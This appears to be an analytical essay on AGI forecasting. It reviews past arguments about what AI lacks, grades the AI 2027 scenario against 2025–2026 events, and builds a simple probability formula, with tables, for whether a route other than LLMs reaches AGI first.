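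Marcus argued in 2018 that reaching human level would take more data than anyone could collect. He was right that AI would need a huge amount of data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by about age twelve, while DeepMind's Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion word-pieces, some 14,000 times as many. But he underestimated the supply, because developers could use most of the internet and then have models generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming. His argument still has force for household robots, because nobody has recordings of robots doing housework on that scale.

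**Rare situations.** Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, warned in 2019 that the world contains endless unlikely situations, and that a system will do much worse on those missing from its training. Driverless cars are the usual example. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but it started years later than the industry had promised, expanded city by city, and has staff who can advise the cars remotely. Mitchell's argument explains fairly well why progress is slow and uneven, but it is a weaker reason to think that current methods will never succeed, since GPT-6 Astra coped with unfamiliar games.

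Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Michael Jordan, a statistician, pointed to problems that researchers had set decades earlier and still hadn't solved. The examples AI Impacts gives are handling objects with a robot arm and answering open-ended questions. LLMs now answer open-ended questions for hundreds of millions of people, though the models still make things up. Robot hands have improved but remain far behind human hands.

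The arguments about language and reasoning have mostly failed, while those about the physical world and reliability have mostly held up. The failures should make us cautious about lists of what AI lacks, including those from 2025 and 2026. But they aren't enough reason to expect the remaining arguments to fail, because the easiest obstacles are overcome first.

Brooks also made a broader argument that no result short of AGI can settle. He suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and AI Impacts quotes him comparing AI to gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and scientists first detected in 2015. Rainer Weiss sketched the successful detection method in 1967, 48 years before it worked. Although Brooks didn't draw this conclusion, his example shows that a long wait for a result doesn't have to mean that everyone has overlooked the right route.

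### Grading AI 2027 on pace and route

AI 2027 gives dates as well as a route, so people can check it as events unfold. It is presented as one of many possible futures, but its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge it on the details. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

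| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on some debatable choices. When the authors averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean rose to 75%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They had also published a graph of coding ability that contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model actually implied.

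In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, partly because it dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low. In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

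Within nine months, the same group judged that events were well behind the scenario and then, on one important measure, ahead of it. Their view of the route hardly changed. They explicitly assess route and speed separately, first asking whether events are "roughly on track" or "veering off in a different direction entirely" and then estimating the speed.

The scenario has predicted the route well so far. It said coding agents would improve first and then speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project considers the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), an outside assessment, also found that the loop from better coding agents to faster research was visible by April, though it relied partly on statements by Anthropic staff. According to The Indian Express, METR found that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from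 people using AI as a research assistant, which is roughly what the scenario describes for this stage.

The clearest technical miss concerns scale. The scenario has much larger training runs, but the authors' best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5 by the end of 2025. They also think that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably further training of the same base model. If so, more of the progress came from later training, and less from size, than in the scenario, which is a change of emphasis within the present route. The section on mid-2026 did worse, because China's government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects, but that prediction was about politics. The authors still think the section was about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind the best American ones and that China would have about 12% of the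 computing power.

It is too early to call the route entirely correct. The predictions that came due by late 2026 were mostly ones that many people in the industry would have made in 2025. The more distinctive ones, such as reasoning in vectors and new learning algorithms, aren't due until 2027. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether those come true, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

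### Listed, but ranked too low

The leading method in AI has surprised experts several times. In the largest surprises, they already knew about the method that succeeded but gave it too little weight, as most engineers did with the Wrights' approach to flight. The Dartmouth proposal included neural networks 57 years before the ImageNet result. Training by reward goes back at least to Turing. Text prediction had fewer supporters, but Hutter had put up money for it by 2006.

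In hindsight, anyone can find precursors of a successful method in old papers, so a fairer test is whether somebody had proposed the method as a way to build general intelligence before it worked. Neural networks clearly pass, because Rosenblatt, Hinton and LeCun had all proposed them. Text prediction only just passes, because Hutter proposed it but his contest excluded the scale that made it work.

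Nobody answering the 2012–2013 poll could have named the transformer, and without it or something equally good, LLMs would probably be much weaker. Ideas not listed in the poll have mattered in AI, but as new components that made an old method work better. I can find no case in this history of an entirely unforeseen learning method overtaking every known one.

One large gap in this evidence is that AGI by a demanding definition hasn't arrived. The history shows which methods produced the best AI of each period, but experts in 1965 and 1982 could point to the best AI of their time, as experts today can. If LLMs stall, a historian in 2050 may describe them as we describe expert systems. Going by the record so far, though, their replacement would most likely come from something people were already working on in 2026 and most of their colleagues thought unpromising.

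## How much probability to give an unexpected route

Many experts say whether they expect a new route to AGI, but few have published a probability for one. A simple formula can turn four guesses into an illustrative probability, and readers can substitute their own guesses. A new route here means at least a new learning method, so an LLM with added memory still counts as the present route.

### A race between two routes

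Suppose there is a probability *q* that the present route can never reach AGI. If it can, it has the same chance of doing so each year until it succeeds, described by a rate *a*. Another route needs *L* more years to mature and then has its own constant rate, *b*.

If the present route can never produce advanced AI, another route will do so first, assuming one eventually works. This possibility adds q to the total.

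If the present route can get there, which has probability 1 − q, it loses only if two things happen. It must fail to produce AGI during the L years when it has no competition, and the chance of that is e^(−aL). The other route must then win the race that follows. Its chance of doing so is its share of the combined rate, b/(a + b), just as someone with one of five raffle tickets wins one time in five. The chance that another route arrives first is therefore

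P = q + (1 − q) × e^(−aL) × b / (a + b)

Most people find it easier to guess a median than a rate. If the rate is constant, it equals 0.693 divided by the median, so a median of 5 years means a rate of 0.139 per year and a median of 20 years means 0.035.

Suppose the present route has a median of 5 years if it can work at all, and another route takes 5 years to mature and then has a median of 20 years. If the present route can work, it has a 50% chance of not arriving in the first 5 years. After that, the other route has 20% of the combined rate, and so a 20% chance of arriving first. If q, the probability that the present route can't work, is 0, the other route's overall chance of arriving first is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If q is 0.3, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. The table keeps the same guesses for the other route and changes the rest.

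| Median for the present route, if it can work | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 19% | 37% | 64% |
| 10 years | 24% | 31% | 46% | 69% |
| 20 years | 42% | 48% | 59% | 77% |

Raising q from 0 to 0.3 adds 27 percentage points in the top row but only 17 in the bottom row. A fast route would nearly always reach advanced AI first unless it was a dead end, whereas a slow route might be overtaken even if it could eventually get there.

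The delay is hard to guess. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, which suggests a delay of about five years. But 26 years passed between the paper that made backpropagation popular and the ImageNet result. With a 26-year delay, the 10% in the first example falls to about 0.5%, and the 37% falls to just over 30%. The longer other routes take to mature, the closer the answer gets to q alone.

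### Why short timelines favour the present route

In the example that gives another route a 37% chance of producing AGI, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. Another route produces only about 15% of those early arrivals, because it spends the first five years maturing, but it produces about 71% of later ones. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by the early 2030s should therefore be fairly confident in the present route too, unless they think another route is already close to working.

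But we can't tell from a median date how likely another route is. The overall median in the same example is about seven and a half years, or 2034, which is close to the Metaculus forecast of about 2033 that Sarma and colleagues report from early 2026. A second forecaster might set q at 0 and give the present route a median of 8.5 years. Her overall median would also be 2034, but she would give another route only a 20% chance.

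The spread of forecast dates gives a little more evidence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If the chance of such AI arriving in a given year, assuming it hadn't arrived already, were constant and the median were the same, the 25% and 75% dates would be about 2029 and 2042. His wider spread fits the view that present methods will either succeed soon or run into serious trouble. One of his reasons for later dates is that existing AI may be fundamentally unsuitable in a way that its other weaknesses hide. But he also considers a shortage of computing power around 2028, which would delay AGI without showing that the method was wrong.

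Waiting should change q. If AGI hasn't arrived after t years, the updated value is

q / (q + (1 − q) × e^(−at))

Someone who starts with q at 0.3 and a median of 5 years should raise q to 0.46 after five years without AGI, and to 0.63 after ten. With a median of 20 years, q would rise only to 0.34 after five years and 0.38 after ten. People who expect the present route to succeed soon therefore have more reason to change their minds if it doesn't.

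Forecasters who never allow for a dead end can keep postponing the date without learning anything about the route. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15–25 years away, no matter when they made the forecast. Likewise, with a constant rate and q at 0, someone who expected AGI in 20 years would still think it was 20 years away after a decade without it.

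### Named alternatives and unlisted routes

The 37% covers every other route, including those nobody has proposed. Suppose named alternatives account for two thirds of the combined rate of other routes and unlisted routes for one third. Named alternatives then get about 25% and unlisted routes about 12%. Giving named alternatives the larger share fits the history of AI, in which the methods that took over were mostly known but unpopular.

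An unlisted route might also need more time, since somebody has to think of it first. If it takes ten years to mature instead of five, its chance falls from 12% to 10%. The fall is small because most of the 12% comes from cases where the present route is a dead end, which leaves plenty of time for another to mature. If some of the named alternatives are also dead ends, the unlisted route's chance should be higher.

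Past technologies offer a rough check on the 12%. Of powered flight, nuclear energy, spaceflight and computer chips, only nuclear energy depended on a route that nobody had listed. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

If an unlisted winner counts as a success, one success in four cases gives an estimate of 2/6, or 33%, under Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by assuming that every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and four cases do little to narrow that range. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 72%, so the cases are compatible with an estimate of either 10% or 60%.

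If we add four changes of method from the history of AI, including the turns to deep learning and text prediction, and count none as unlisted, the estimate falls to 20%, with an interval of about 3% to 48%. Both intervals account only for chance error in a small random sample. These cases are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Forecasters of AGI dates have faced a similar problem. Tom Davidson's 2021 framework, published by Open Philanthropy, treats each year of AI research as another attempt to build AGI and uses a more general form of Laplace's rule. Epoch AI notes that the results depend heavily on the chance of success assumed for the first year, which comes from a subjective choice of comparable cases. Davidson gave most weight to a comparison with ambitious goals in science and engineering, which implied at least a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. Applying the plain rule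 to the 64 years without AGI between the Dartmouth workshop and 2020 gives a chance of about 20% by 2036. Both estimates use the same record of failures, so the difference comes from the starting assumption.

### Where each position would set the inputs

The four positions on the route disagree about different inputs. The values in the table are guesses at what a typical supporter of each position might choose, since hardly any supporters have published figures.

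| Position | q | Median for the present route, if it can work | Other routes | Chance that another route arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods will be enough | 0.05 | 3 years | 5-year delay, then a median of 20 | 9% |
| A named alternative will win | 0.9 | 10 years | 5-year delay, then a median of 10 | 94% |
| The decisive method is unlisted | 0.6 | 20 years | 10-year delay, then a median of 30 | 71% |
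| The route hardly matters | 0.3 | Any | Developed only if the present route stalls | 30% |

Supporters of present methods can admit some chance of a dead end and still give an unexpected route a low probability, because they expect present methods to succeed before a rival is ready. Their answer depends mostly on q. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.3 would raise their answer from 9% to 33%.

Byrnes is the clearest example of a high q, though he says he could be wrong about LLMs. His range of 5 to 25 years for the next method fits the delay and median in the table. LeCun's estimate is similar, since Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying that human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. When q is 0.9, the probability of an unexpected route is at least 90%, so the speed of either route hardly affects it.

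People who expect an unlisted method have a harder case to make, because Popper's and Stanford's arguments don't show that LLMs will fail. To defend a q of 0.6, they have to use evidence from LeCun, Byrnes and other critics of LLMs, and then explain why those critics' own proposals will fail too.

Alexander's view simplifies the formula. He argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that companies won't risk a new method while LLMs still improve. If so, another route makes little progress unless the present one stalls, and its chance of arriving first is roughly q. On his view, q would have little effect on the date.

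All these inputs are easy to change and hard to check. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a participant admits his median for superintelligence depends on whom he has talked to most recently. It is decades away after he talks to some colleagues, and less than ten years away after he talks to others, including Kokotajlo. The release of o1 also persuaded him that the leading companies could change their methods when returns diminish.

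Most people would benefit from using wider ranges than feel natural. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. He found that both enthusiasts and sceptics were overconfident in this way on every question. Someone who can't choose between medians of 5 and 20 years for the present route, or between 0 and 0.3 for q, could give the four combinations equal weight. The average is again 37%, but the four answers range from 10% to 59%.

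### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two routes as separate, although developers often combine methods. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. He said his company hoped to bring its promising ideas into the main branch of Gemini, its family of models. If AGI arrived that way, scaling alone would have failed, but the present route might still have produced it. Someone who counts such a system as part of the present route should set q lower than someone who counts it as a new route. Many doubts about scaling concern a missing part, so not all of them should raise q.

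The routes also compete for the same researchers and chips. If LLMs stopped improving, companies would move money to other methods, so b would rise. Another route would then arrive sooner, but its chance of arriving first wouldn't change much, because the present route would probably have failed already.

AI could speed up the search for rival routes, but this wouldn't necessarily make them more likely to succeed first. If AI halved all three times in the first example, the present route would have a median of 2.5 years, and the other route would have a delay of 2.5 years and then a median of 10. The other route's probability would still be 10%, because the formula depends only on the ratios between the times. If AI halved only the other route's times, that probability would rise to 24%. It would fall below 10% if AI mostly helped developers improve existing systems, which seems at least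 as likely, since an automated search favours quick gains.

Byrnes expects LLMs to help researchers find the next method, but only as search engines and programming libraries already do. Even if LLMs found it by themselves, he isn't sure he would care, because he is worried about the system that follows. In *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, he says that he and people who expect LLMs to invent a better method disagree less than it might seem. They would still disagree about which route came first. If an LLM can do nearly all AI research without help, many people would say that it is already AGI and that its invention came afterwards.

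### Published estimates of the same quantity

One commenter who disputes Byrnes's account has published an estimate close to the quantity in the formula. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs are the key method, including LLMs that developers improve with reinforcement learning. That leaves 35% for everything else, compared with about 15% in the worked example for arrivals within ten years. He says that he hasn't thought the figure through very carefully and finds it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He gives only about a 30% chance that developers reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs, so the present route becomes the less likely one when the target is superintelligence rather than AGI.

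Other forecasts cover larger or smaller changes. Forecasts on Barnett's question about deep learning leave a probability of 5% (median) or about 15% (mean) for the largest kind of surprise. A new learning method would be a smaller surprise, so its probability should be higher.

Forecasts about the transformer cover much smaller changes. In Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020), 65 forecasters gave a 90% chance that designs derived from the transformer would still lead in December 2025. The site's forecast for January 2027 was 72% in autumn 2024 and 92% at another time.

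Traders on play-money markets have been less sure. The market *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* gave an 80% chance that the best AI system in January 2027 would be recognisable as a slightly modified version of the LLMs of 2024. For January 2030, the chance was 52%. Together these figures imply that such LLMs have about a 13% chance of losing their lead in each year between those dates. At that rate, if the median forecast put AGI five years away, there would be about an even chance that something else would take the lead first. However, only four people had traded, so the market is very weak evidence.

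*When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?* gave a 70% chance that this would happen by 2030. The market had 25 traders, but its prices are odd because they imply a 20% chance by the end of 2025, 60% by the end of 2026, and only ten points more over the next four years. Even if the 70% were reliable, the winning model would be an LLM, and probably a neural network trained to predict text, so most people would call it a new component rather than a new route.

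A q between 0.1 and 0.3 for a new learning method or something larger, and a median of 5 to 10 years for the present route, seem the easiest guesses to defend. Critics have been wrong too often about what LLMs can't do to justify a q near 0.9. But a q near zero is also hard to justify, because nobody has shown that LLMs can keep learning for years as people do, and no theory guarantees that they will. Under those guesses, another route has a 19–46% chance of arriving first. If unlisted routes account for a third of that, their chance is about 6–15%.
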